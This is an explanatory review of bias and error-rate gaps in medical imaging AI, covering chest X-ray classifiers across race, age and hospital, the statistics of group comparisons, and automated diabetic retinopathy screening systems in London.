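Systematic errors in the labels are harder to detect. If doctors overlook disease in Black patients, the reports and the labels will record some ill patients as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will then look accurate, and one that finds the overlooked disease will look wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that, on such data, a biased model might show no gap while a fair one did. Reading the gap as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are sound. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be sound too, and the model would have had no biased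 labels to learn from.

This argument is strong, but it does not explain the observed gap. When a fair model finds disease that a doctor overlooked, the finding is counted as a false alarm. Overlooked disease in the test labels would therefore add false alarms in Black patients, but the study found fewer. The measured rate of missed disease would stay the same, or be too low if doctors and models miss the same faint signs. Biased training labels could still have raised that rate by teaching the model to classify similar images as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected this effect, which they called bias amplification, but they had no independent diagnoses to test it.

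They published a reply to both critiques. According to The Pathologist, they agreed with several points about prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases which developers must address before anyone uses such models in clinics. This claim is more modest than the original one, that the models themselves systematically underdiagnose, and the critics had already accepted much of it.

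### Test sets matched for age and disease

Glocker and colleagues tested the objections about age and prevalence. They trained networks on X-rays of White, Asian and Black patients from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and measured the gaps between groups on ordinary test sets. Then they drew new test sets from the same images, in which the three groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates. The table converts their results to the share of images with disease that the model classified as negative.

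| Missed disease, White / Black patients | Original test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Any disease ("no finding"), MIMIC-CXR | 19% / 25% | 20% / 21% |
| Any disease ("no finding"), CheXpert | 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 16% / 21% | 15% / 20% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 23% / 29% | 22% / 28% |

AUROC for "no finding" was nearly the same in each group throughout, at 0.85 for both White and Black patients in the original MIMIC-CXR test set. Matching removed nearly all of the "no finding" gap, which is good evidence for the critics, but it did not change the gap in missed effusions. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. AUROC supports this in the matched CheXpert data, where it was 0.85 for Black and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients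 (0.90 versus 0.89), so the problem there looks more like a shift in scores.

The researchers also tested each network on the other hospital's patients, and the gaps hardly changed. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, both networks missed disease in 19% of White patients' images and 25% of Black patients' images. Glocker and colleagues infer from this that the gaps come from the test patients and not from the model. The inference is fairly weak, because the two collections have the same kind of automated labels, and both networks could have learned the same bias from them.

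A model could also contribute to the gap by recognising a patient's race and using it as a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that the internal features of disease models contain substantial information about age, race and sex, and linked this to gaps between groups. Glocker and colleagues also predicted race from such features, with an AUROC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients in CheXpert. But they got the same AUROC using features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. A model's features can therefore contain information about race even if its diagnoses do not use it. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race, though they could not rule out a weak effect.

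### Milder disease in one group

Matching the share of healthy patients cannot by itself change a rate calculated only among ill patients, so the matched test sets must have contained a different selection of ill patients. In the original MIMIC-CXR test set, 38% of White patients' images with a finding showed an effusion, compared with 26% of Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that effusions were underrepresented among missed patients and lung lesions were overrepresented. White patients therefore probably had a larger share of easily detected diseases.

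Severity has the same effect. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild cases in every group. Each group below has 100 ill patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease found | 76 of 80 | 38 of 40 |
| Mild disease found | 12 of 20 | 36 of 60 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 74% |

The model is equally likely to detect disease of the same severity in both groups, but its sensitivity is 14 points lower in group B, where most patients have mild disease. Retraining the model not to use group membership would not help, since it already doesn't use it. Lowering the threshold for group B alone would close the gap, but mildly ill patients in group B would then have a better chance of detection than equally ill patients in group A.

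Case mix can also hide a real problem. Suppose a third group had 90 severe and 10 mild cases, and the model found only 82% of the severe cases and 40% of the mild ones. Its sensitivity would be 78%, higher than in group B, even though it would miss a larger share of both severe and mild cases.

AUROC also depends on case mix. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by their probability, before the X-ray, of having each disease. For pleural effusion, AUROC was 0.942 in the quarter of patients with the lowest probability and 0.876 in the quarter with the highest. Two groups with different probabilities before the X-ray could therefore have different AUROCs even if the model scored similar patients the same way.

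### How the X-ray was taken

Radiographers normally take a chest X-ray with the patient standing and the beam passing from back to front (the posteroanterior or PA view). If a patient is too ill to stand, they take it from front to back (the anteroposterior or AP view). *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021) found that its model made more errors on AP images, and that the errors were more strongly associated with the view than with any other attribute it considered.

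The mix of X-ray views differs by race. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that AP images made up 76% of White, 72% of Asian, 69% of Black and 66% of Hispanic patients' X-rays. A model can learn that AP images tend to come from sicker patients and give those images higher disease scores. At a shared threshold, it would then miss more disease on PA images, which are more common among Black and Hispanic patients.

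Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, tested setting a separate threshold for each view, a remedy that does not require knowing the patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues report the resulting differences between the highest and lowest of three race groups in MIMIC-CXR, for a model that detects any finding.

| Gap between race groups | One threshold | One threshold per view |
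|---|---|---|
| **Trained on MIMIC-CXR** | | |
| Sensitivity | 7.7 points | 4.2 points |
| False alarms | 9.2 points | 7.9 points |
| **Trained on CheXpert** | | |
| Sensitivity | 7.5 points | 5.4 points |
| False alarms | 10.9 points | 10.5 points |

Setting a separate threshold for each view removed nearly half of the sensitivity gap in the first model and just over a quarter in the second, but made little difference to false alarms. Chance alone would produce a sensitivity gap of less than two points, so the remaining gaps are probably real.

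Lotter's result does not show that the direction of the beam causes the gap. View is closely tied to how ill the patient is, so setting a separate threshold for each view also corrects for some differences in severity. The mix of views also differs too little between Black and White patients to explain much of the gap by itself. If a model missed disease in 15% of AP images and 30% of PA images, this difference would raise the miss rate for Black patients by only about one percentage point relative to White patients.

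Breast tissue leaves the lung tissue behind it underexposed on an X-ray. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) investigated whether this contributes to the gaps between women and men. If it does, some of the information would be missing from the image, and a new threshold could not restore it.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A table of error rates by race or sex would look the same whichever of these causes was at work, so telling them apart requires further comparisons.

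| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Radiologists relabel a sample from each group without knowing the patients' group, or later diagnoses replace the reports |
| Different diseases or severity | Sensitivity for one disease at the same severity |
| Age | Error rates within age bands |
| Image acquisition | Error rates within one view and one type of machine |
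| The model | Error rates in patients alike in all these respects, with reliable labels |

Public chest X-ray datasets usually record age and view, so researchers can compare patients who match on both. Lotfinia and colleagues held hospital, view and age band fixed and still found race gaps in false alarms in most of their models. But the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record only whether a disease is present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned, so researchers cannot use them to match patients by severity.

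## One shared threshold tested across 432 imaging models

Most studies of chest X-ray classifiers examined only one or a few networks, so the gaps they found could have been specific to those networks. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 432 classifiers and compared patient groups in each. Two American hospitals in their data record patients' race. Within each hospital, none of 117 chest X-ray models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but the difference in false-positive rate was significant in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

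### Thirteen encoders and one threshold per model

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers summarising its contents. The 13 public encoders in the study produce between 384 and 1,152 numbers per image. Three were trained on chest X-rays or other medical images, two specialise in skin, two in the retina, and six are general-purpose. Lotfinia and colleagues left the encoders unchanged, or "frozen", and fitted a small classifier to each encoder's output for each diagnosis. Each pairing of an encoder with a diagnosis counts as one model.

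| Images | Encoders | Diagnoses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 9 | 13 | 117 |
| Skin | 8 | 1 (malignant or benign) | 8 |
| Retina | 8 | 1 (glaucoma) | 8 |
| Chest X-rays, replication | 23 | 13 | 299 |

For the replication, the researchers trained 22 more encoders and added an untrained one with random weights. The data comprised 702,206 images: 650,207 chest X-rays from six collections, 41,999 skin images from three and 10,000 retinal images from one.

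Each model used a single threshold for all patients, set to give 80% sensitivity on the validation images. A model that meets this target misses one in five cases of disease, which is more than many hospitals would accept.

### Ranking differences and threshold differences

Error rates can differ between groups because a model ranks cases less accurately in one group, which requires a better model, or because that group's scores are shifted, which a different threshold could in principle correct. Lotfinia and colleagues investigated which cause is more common in medical imaging.

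For race in chest X-rays, they concluded that the gaps arise when the shared threshold is applied, not in how the models rank the X-rays. At the hospital with 107 significant FPR gaps, the median gap was 12 additional false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, compared with six at the other hospital. The 299 replication models showed the same pattern, including those built on the encoder with random weights. The gap can therefore appear even when the encoder has not learned from other images, which makes the patients, their labels or the small final classifier more likely sources.

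At a fixed threshold, a shift in scores changes the two error rates in opposite directions. Suppose AUROC is 0.85 in two groups and scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the threshold gives an FPR of 32% in the first group and 20% in the second, sensitivity will be 84% in the first and 73% in the second. The second group therefore has 12 fewer false alarms per 100 healthy patients but 11 more missed cases per 100 ill patients.

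Lotfinia and colleagues found this trade-off in their models. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed findings, as patients under 40 did. A table of false positives alone would make the models look especially good for young patients, even though the models are more likely to miss disease in this group.

A study that reported only AUROC would miss both problems. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) is a recent example. It compares ways of adapting encoders to MIMIC-CXR, measuring AUROC by sex, age, race and X-ray view.

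In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) provide independent support for this pattern. They trained a single network on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 1,757 X-rays from five race groups. For the "no finding" label, specificity differed significantly by race but AUROC did not. They also plotted the ROC curves of White and Black patients, which were similar, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each. The plot matters because equal AUROCs alone do not establish that two groups have the same curve, as the invented group C showed.

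### How large an AUROC gap could have gone unnoticed

Part of the contrast between 107 significant gaps and none may come from the two measures themselves, because a small change in AUROC can correspond to a considerable change in FPR. If the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is held at 80%, a fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.82 raises the FPR from 27% to 33%. That six-point rise is as large as the median race gap at the second hospital. An AUROC difference of this size would matter to patients, but a significance test could easily miss it.

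Having few ill patients also makes AUROC less precise, but not FPR. In the combined chest X-ray test set, the smallest race group had 339 X-rays with pleural effusion, 34 with a fracture and 20 with the label "pleural other". For effusion, the lack of a significant AUROC gap is fairly good evidence that any difference in ranking is small, but for the rarest findings it is hardly evidence at all. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) likewise concludes from its wide, overlapping intervals that its samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

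### Why the best-minus-worst gap is never zero

With more than two groups, researchers often summarise the differences by subtracting the lowest rate from the highest. Suppose a classifier's true FPR is 30% in every group. In a real test set, the lowest and highest rates might be 28% and 33% by chance, which gives a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap can't be negative, so these chance differences don't average out to zero across test sets.

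The table gives the average gap for this fair classifier, using the normal approximation.

| Healthy patients per group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 points | 7.8 points | 10.7 points |
| 400 | 2.6 points | 3.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 1,600 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |

Adding groups increases the chance gap even if every group stays the same size. Splitting patients by race and then by sex and age also makes the groups smaller, which increases it further. Very small groups also have a problem that *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) calls jaggedness. With ten healthy patients, for example, the observed FPR can be 20% or 30% but not 25%.

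Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the upward bias affects all the common summaries of group differences, including the average distance from the mean. For the variance they give an exact expression:

average observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

Suppose the false positive rates of five groups, each with 400 healthy patients, have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, or a variance of 9. At a rate of 30%, the sampling variance is 30 × 70 / 400 = 5.25, so more than half of the apparent variance is noise. Subtracting it leaves 3.75, which is a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

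A confidence interval may not fix this. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the test set and recalculates the gap in each. The observed rates already differ by chance, and resampling adds more random variation. For the fair classifier with five groups of 400, the average gap is 5.3 points in the original data and about 7.5 in the resamples. The interval also tends to exclude zero, because a best-minus-worst gap is zero only if all the groups tie. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both the sampling variance and the variance that the bootstrap adds. On a real income dataset, the differences between groups were significant with uncorrected measures but not with the corrected one.

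Lotfinia and colleagues handled the problem by simulation. In each of 2,000 runs, they gave every group the same true performance, drew a random result for each group based on its actual size, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest results. The average simulated gap is the gap to expect from a fair model, and the p-value is the share of runs with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

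An earlier version of their paper applied this method to a test set of 125,992 X-rays from all six collections. The table shows the median race gaps in AUROC for four of the 13 findings.

| Finding | Positive X-rays in smallest race group | Observed AUROC gap | Average gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 339 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
| Pneumonia | 136 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| Fracture | 34 | 0.147 | 0.066 |
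| Pleural other | 20 | 0.077 | 0.083 |

Fracture has the largest gap between races, but a fair model would produce nearly half of it by chance, so race may not matter most for fractures. For "pleural other", chance accounts for the entire gap.

### Eighty-nine published gaps

The simulation needs only the size of each group and the overall performance, so Lotfinia and colleagues could also apply it to other researchers' results. They screened 22 studies and found nine that published enough information. Those nine reported 89 gaps between groups, of which 41 were larger than chance would explain. For 22 of the gaps, a fair model would show a larger gap on average than the study had reported.

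Forty of 53 gaps in sensitivity or FPR exceeded chance, but only one of 36 gaps in AUROC did. This resembles the chest X-ray result, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Twenty of the AUROC gaps come from one study of abdominal CT scans, with between 75 and 127 cases per group, and another eight come from the 656 photographs in the DDI skin dataset. Most AUROC differences would go undetected in groups of that size.

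A gap within the range of chance can also support a study's conclusion. The CT study examined a method of protecting patients' privacy during training and concluded that it did not worsen discrimination by age or sex. None of the study's 20 gaps exceeded chance, which is consistent with that conclusion. Gaps can also exceed chance when groups are small. In a study of tissue slides, the smallest groups had between nine and 100 slides, and chance explained a median of 68% of the six reported gaps, but three of the six were too large for chance alone.

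### Repeated X-rays of the same patient

Everything so far assumes that each image is independent evidence. MIMIC-CXR has 243,345 frontal X-rays of 63,945 patients, nearly four each, and CheXpert has almost three per patient. A patient who spends weeks in intensive care may have dozens. If a model mistakes that patient's old scar for a lung lesion, it will probably do so in every image, and 20 false positives will then reflect one mistake about one person.

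Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect of counting images instead of patients by assigning groups at random, so that no real difference between them could exist. A sound test at the 5% level should then give a significant result about 5% of the time. When they counted images, 52% of the tests for a gap in false positive rate (FPR) were significant.

For a simple comparison of two groups, an error rate of 52% means that the margin of error is about three times too small, as if the test set held nine times as much information as it does. Many published comparisons on these collections may have this fault, since papers usually print the image count. The average chance gaps in the table of four findings were also calculated from image counts, so they are probably too low.

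The remedy is to resample patients. Lotfinia and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, each time choosing patients at random and including all of their X-rays. If a person has 30 X-rays, all 30 are included or left out together, so the results vary as much as they would with a different set of people.

Sutariya and Petersen made the images independent more simply, by keeping one X-ray per patient, which left 41,168. They picked the X-ray with the most disease labels to reduce labelling errors. This discards most of the data, and it selects patients at their sickest, so the error rates would not apply to a hospital's ordinary X-rays.

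### A correction for 117 tests

Testing 117 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about six significant results by chance, even if no real gaps existed. Lotfinia and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results.

The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 117 tests and a 5% limit, it finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 117 and counts every result up to that position as significant. At that limit, about five of the 107 significant FPR gaps could be expected to be false, which would not change the conclusion.

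The same rule is much stricter when few models have small p-values. For 107 models to be significant, the 107th smallest p-value has to be below 0.046. If only one model had a real gap, its p-value would have to be below 0.0004. Moderate differences in AUROC in a few of the 117 models would probably not remain significant after the correction, but differences of that size across many models would have a good chance.

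Sutariya and Petersen used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery and is usually stricter. They also ran fewer tests by comparing each group with patients outside it instead of comparing every pair of groups. If researchers look at the results first and test only the groups that look worst, correcting for just the tests they report can't account for the groups they left out.

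Neither correction makes the 117 models independent experiments, because the nine encoders were tested on the same patients with the same labels. If the ill Black patients in one hospital's test set happened to have unusually faint signs of disease, the results for all nine encoders would be affected. The agreement between encoders is good evidence that the choice of encoder doesn't matter much, but only the second hospital provides new patients.

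### Mixing hospitals in one test set

Another flaw in the combined test set was that comparing the race categories "White" and "Other" largely meant comparing hospitals. The later analysis avoided this by keeping the hospitals separate. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. The researchers put every patient from the other four collections into "Other", along with the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients who belonged there. Of the 68,521 X-rays in that category, 52,038 came from the four collections that don't record race.

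Mixing can create a gap that exists in neither hospital. Suppose a model has an FPR of 15% for everybody at one hospital and 35% for everybody at another, perhaps because their machines produce different images. If 80% of group A's healthy patients come from the first hospital and 80% of group B's come from the second, the combined figures are:

| | First hospital | Second hospital | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
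| Group A | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| Group B | 15% | 35% | 31% |

The apparent 12-point gap is entirely due to where the patients were treated. Separate thresholds for A and B would reduce the gap in the combined data but create one within each hospital, where there had been none.

The median race gap in FPR was 24.5 points in the combined chest X-ray data, but 12 and 6 points within the separate hospitals. The analyses also differed in other ways, so not all of this large drop can be attributed to separating the hospitals. The change in AUROC is more important. In the combined data, the race gap in AUROC exceeded chance in 79 of 130 pairings of encoder and finding, which suggested that the models ranked patients less well in some race groups. Within each hospital, no race gap in AUROC was significant.

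Using two of the encoders, Lotfinia and colleagues also treated the collection as if it were a patient group. The median AUROC gap was 0.095 between collections and 0.100 between the two X-ray views, compared with 0.081 between race groups. The combined race gap remained when the views were separated, at 0.066 in AP images and 0.090 in PA images.

Hospitals can also differ in how they define the groups. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of privacy and fairness in chest X-ray models, notes that the race labels it used for CheXpert include Hispanic patients in the other groups. MIMIC-CXR lists them separately. A hospital with more categories will tend to have a larger gap between its best and worst groups, so the medians of 12 and six are not enough to conclude that one hospital's patients are treated less equally.

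### Age, insurance and race-balanced training

Race differences appeared mainly at the threshold, but age groups also differed in AUROC. In the combined data, the AUROC gap between age groups exceeded chance in 116 of 130 pairings and was largest for lung opacity (0.154) and an enlarged heart (0.115). Some of the gap comes from how the X-rays were taken, since the median gap fell from 0.074 to 0.044 among AP images but stayed at 0.074 among PA images. The combined data also include children's X-rays from a single source, which makes the effects of age and hospital hard to separate.

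*A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* tested three frozen encoders on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The encoders missed 63% to 80% of clots in patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% in those aged 75 to 90. Two of them ranked the younger patients' scans barely better than chance (AUROC 0.508). Lowering the threshold for those two would find more of the younger patients' clots, but it would flag about the same share of younger patients without clots as of those with them.

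The median AUROC gap between sexes in the combined chest X-ray data was 0.009, about a tenth of the race and age gaps. The sex gap exceeded chance in 35 of 104 pairings.

Gaps between insurance groups shrank when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same age band. Medicare mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, so comparing Medicare patients with privately insured ones largely means comparing older patients with younger ones. A hospital that adjusted its thresholds by insurer would be using insurance as a poor substitute for age.

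The researchers then tried to reduce the race gap by changing the encoders' training data. They used three training methods: matching two altered copies of the same X-ray, predicting the labelled findings, and matching X-rays to their written reports. For each method, they trained one set of encoders on the original data and another on data resampled so that the race groups were equally common.

Balancing the data did not help. The gap in FPR within hospitals persisted, and in the combined data the median race gap in AUROC changed by −0.002 to +0.008, depending on the method. None of the 26 comparisons for each method was significant. Neither removing words about patients' race, sex or age from the reports nor adding a sentence that stated all three changed the race gap significantly.

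These experiments give good reason to doubt that more balanced pretraining data would be enough. Balanced data might still help when training the small classifier on top, which learned from the ordinary mixture of patients in these experiments. Equal numbers also don't remove other differences between the groups, such as disease severity.

### Skin and retinal images

The skin and retinal test sets are much smaller. The table gives the median AUROC gaps from the earlier version of the paper, which used nine encoders for each kind of image, including one with random weights.

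| | Observed AUROC gap | Average gap by chance | Encoders with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skin** | | | |
| Age | 0.068 | 0.023 | 9 of 9 |
| Skin type | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0 of 9 |
| Sex | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0 of 9 |
| **Retina** | | | |
| Age | 0.087 | 0.050 | 2 of 9 |
| Race | 0.067 | 0.038 | 1 of 9 |
| Hispanic or not | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0 of 9 |
| Sex | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0 of 9 |

The age gap in skin images is convincing and fits the German melanoma study, in which AUROC fell with age. The skin-type gap is slightly larger but was not significant for any encoder. This is because far fewer images have a recorded skin type, and only 2,375 of those show types V or VI.

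With three groups of equal size, a gap must be about twice its average chance value to be significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for multiple tests. The average chance gap here was 0.037, so a significant gap would have to be about 0.074, and the observed gap was 0.072. The "0 of 9" result is therefore not evidence that these encoders rank lesions equally well in dark and light skin.

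The retinal collection has one image for each of 10,000 patients, so repeated images are not a problem. But only 1,448 of the patients are Black and 827 are Asian, and some of those were used for training. The race gap of 0.067 is similar in size to the one in the combined chest X-ray data, where it was often significant. These two collections therefore neither confirm nor contradict the claim that group differences arise mainly at the threshold. Testing that claim would require many more patients from the smaller groups.

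### Frozen encoders and untested thresholds

Many developers adjust the whole network to the disease instead of freezing the encoder. This usually improves the network and might also change the gaps between groups. In the earlier version of the paper, Lotfinia and colleagues compared four degrees of adjustment in two encoders. Median AUROC rose from 0.785 with a frozen encoder to 0.830 with full adjustment, and the median race gap in AUROC fell from 0.079 to 0.062, with no significant trend. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, which also relied on frozen encoders, warns that their output can lose signs of small lesions. A fully trained network might find those lesions more easily in some groups than in others.

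Sutariya and Petersen's network was fully trained, and it also showed unequal specificity with similar AUROC. Freezing therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, at least for the "no finding" label in Boston. Results could differ at other hospitals, since all the within-hospital evidence on race comes from two American institutions.

Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers and hospitals to examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. This is reasonable advice, but their within-hospital analysis did not test whether changing the thresholds would work. The earlier version tested this on the combined data, using a separate threshold for each race group, chosen to give 80% sensitivity on the validation images. The race gap in FPR, which had a median of 24.5 points, fell by a median of seven points. The gap in sensitivity, which had a median of 17.7 points, fell by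 7.5. Some of the remaining gaps may have come from mixing hospitals, and some from choosing thresholds based on very few ill patients in the smallest groups.

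## False positives in eye and breast screening programmes

Screening programmes test people without symptoms, most of whom don't have the disease, so even a modest false positive rate (FPR) can affect thousands of them. In diabetic eye screening and breast screening, however, a person usually reviews the images first when the software gives a positive result. The effect on patients of a difference in FPR between groups therefore depends on the outcome of that review.

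### Eight systems in North East London

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age people. The English health service photographs the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two, and up to three trained graders examine the photographs from each visit. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested whether software could do the first reading of these photographs.

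The researchers invited 25 companies, and eight supplied a system. Some companies that withdrew said they weren't confident their software would do well on the data, so the eight systems may be better than average. The researchers ran all eight on 202,886 consecutive visits to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022, with 1.2 million images from 126,365 people. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. No company had trained its system on this programme's images, and none could see the graders' verdicts.

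The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye. Graders record retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate to severe, or proliferative (the most dangerous stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow). They also record maculopathy, which is damage at the centre of the retina. They call a patient "referable" if retinopathy is at least moderate or there is any maculopathy. In three-quarters of the 24,479 referable visits, the patient had mild retinopathy with maculopathy.

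With this standard, as with the chest X-ray labels, correctly detecting disease can count as a false positive. A second grader checks every visit where the first grader sees retinopathy, but only 10% of those where the first grader sees none, so a visit where the first grader overlooks disease usually stays on record as healthy. Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that graders miss 11% of mild retinopathy. At that rate, about 4,900 of the 131,669 apparently healthy visits, or 4%, would have shown mild disease. That could explain a good part of the lowest FPR in the study, 4.3%, but very little of the highest, 61.4%.

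### Images that nobody can read

A result counted as positive if the system detected any retinopathy, could not assess the images or failed for a technical reason. A patient whose cataract hides the retina from the camera, for example, needs an examination with a special microscope, and a negative result would wrongly send them home. Some false positives are therefore cases where the software produced no assessment, and the published tables do not separate these from cases where it mistakenly detected disease.

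Counting unreadable images as positive protects patients only if the system detects that they are unreadable. The graders judged 5,622 visits ungradable. EyeArt, one of the eight systems, classified only 4% of these visits as negative, but another, MONA, classified 64% as negative. The study's main sensitivity figures exclude these visits. Including them lowers MONA's sensitivity for referable disease from 84% to 75% overall, and from 76% to 59% in patients aged 75 and over. Older patients are the most affected because graders could not read the images from 7% of their visits, compared with 0.6% at ages 30 to 44.

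### Equal precision is not equal performance

Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, explain why the study needed 200,000 visits. Proliferative retinopathy occurs in only 0.5% to 1% of patients. With 100,000 visits, they expected 200 to 300 cases each among White and South Asian patients but only 100 to 150 among Black patients. At that size, the lower ends of the confidence intervals could differ by up to five percentage points even if a system were equally sensitive in all three groups. Doubling the number of visits would reduce the difference to about one point, which the researchers had agreed in advance to treat as equitable. The study reached its target, with 677 cases in White, 672 in South Asian and 374 in Black patients.

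Planning a study to measure performance equally precisely in every group is good practice, because it gives a failure in the smallest group a fair chance of being noticed. But a system could miss twice as much disease in one group as in another, and the study would still be equally precise about both. Rudnicka and colleagues refer in one place to "equitable precision in performance" and in another to "equitable performance across population subgroups". Only the second phrase means that the systems work equally well for everyone.

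Fajtl and colleagues had planned to test for group differences with regression models, using a very strict significance level. They instead compared the percentages directly, citing the large sample. This was reasonable, because with so many visits even trivial differences would be statistically significant. But the published percentages do not separate the effect of age from that of ethnicity, which a regression could have done.

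### Where the 44 points come from

All eight systems found at least 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy. Each system's sensitivity for it varied by less than three percentage points among the three main ethnic groups and by at most seven across ages. False positive rates varied much more. The table gives the share of retinopathy-free visits that each system flagged, using figures by age from the *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025).

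| System | FPR, all ages | Under 30 | 30 to 44 | 75 and over | Proliferative retinopathy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 4.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 9.6% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 97.1% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 9.8% | 6.7% | 25.7% | 95.8% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 30.0% | 10.4% | 35.4% | 97.7% |
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 30.0% | 17.3% | 46.4% | 99.4% |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 21.3% | 18.9% | 63.2% | 98.7% |
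| EyeCheckup | 50.6% | 34.7% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 97.5% |
| NEC | 61.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 71.3% | 99.5% |

Rudnicka and colleagues report that false positive rates varied within systems by 0.5 to 44 percentage points. The largest difference was in DRISTi, between patients aged 30 to 44 and those aged 75 and over. The smallest was between men and women in MONA, NEC and Retmarker. Every system except MONA had an age gap of more than 15 points. MONA's gap was five points, but its false positive rate still tripled between the two age groups. Chance can't explain these age gaps, because even the smallest age group had 2,790 visits without retinopathy.

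Patients under 30 also had more false positives than those aged 30 to 44 in seven of the eight systems. Comparing only the youngest and oldest groups would therefore make Retmarker's gap look like five points instead of 25.

Rudnicka and colleagues attribute the systems' weaker performance in the oldest patients to poor images, caused by problems such as cataracts or small pupils. The results for DRISTi fit this explanation better than a simple shift in scores. Its sensitivity for mild retinopathy with maculopathy rises only from 81% at ages 30 to 44 to 87% at 75 and over, while its FPR rises from 19% to 63%. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC for telling these patients from healthy ones would be about 0.89 in the younger group and 0.71 in the older one. These estimates are rough, partly because unreadable images count as positive whatever their score, but they suggest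 that DRISTi is much worse at distinguishing healthy from diseased eyes in older people, which a different threshold would not fix.

### Ethnic gaps in opposite directions

DRISTi and Retmarker produced more false positives in White patients, while EyeArt and MONA produced more in Black patients.

| | FPR, White | FPR, Black | Mild disease with maculopathy found, White | Mild disease with maculopathy found, Black |
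|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 50.3% | 32.6% | 87.7% | 80.4% |
| Retmarker | 27.4% | 17.3% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| EyeArt | 23.2% | 36.2% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| MONA | 2.6% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 80.3% |

In all four systems, the group with more false positives also had more of its disease found. A shift in scores produces this pattern at a shared threshold, as in the chest X-ray models. On the same bell-curve assumption, DRISTi's AUROC would be about 0.79 for White patients and 0.82 for Black patients, so it seems to rank Black patients' images at least as well as White patients' images.

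White patients in the programme are older, averaging 64 years compared with 61 for Black patients, but this explains little of DRISTi's gap. If its FPR depended only on age, it would be about three points higher in White patients, but the actual difference is 18 points. Age alone would also make EyeArt's FPR slightly higher in White patients, but it was 13 points lower.

All the systems processed the same photographs, yet the group with more false alarms differed between systems. Darker retinal pigment or a different mixture of disease can't by itself explain this. The way each company trained its system and set its threshold must matter too. A health service therefore can't assume that one company's results by ethnic group will hold for another's.

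### What the triage defence covers

"Equitable performance" is a poor description of these false positive rates, but the unevenness is much less serious than it looks because the systems are meant for triage. Rudnicka and colleagues propose that the software read the images first and that human graders examine only the visits it flags. At present, a human examines every visit, so a healthy patient with a false positive would get the same reading as today.

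For every 1,000 healthy visits, DRISTi would save graders 811 readings at ages 30 to 44 and 368 at ages 75 and over. The software would not cause extra hospital appointments for older patients, but they might wait longer for their results than people who receive an immediate negative. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that differences by age might require systems tailored to age.

The defence would fail if a positive call led straight to a hospital. The programme expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. At the thresholds in the table, only Remidio meets both standards overall, with 87% and 81%. In patients aged 75 and over, it meets neither, with 82% and 72%, and nor does any other system meet both. (Six of the systems have a second threshold for more severe disease, which raises fewer false alarms and would suit direct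 referral better.)

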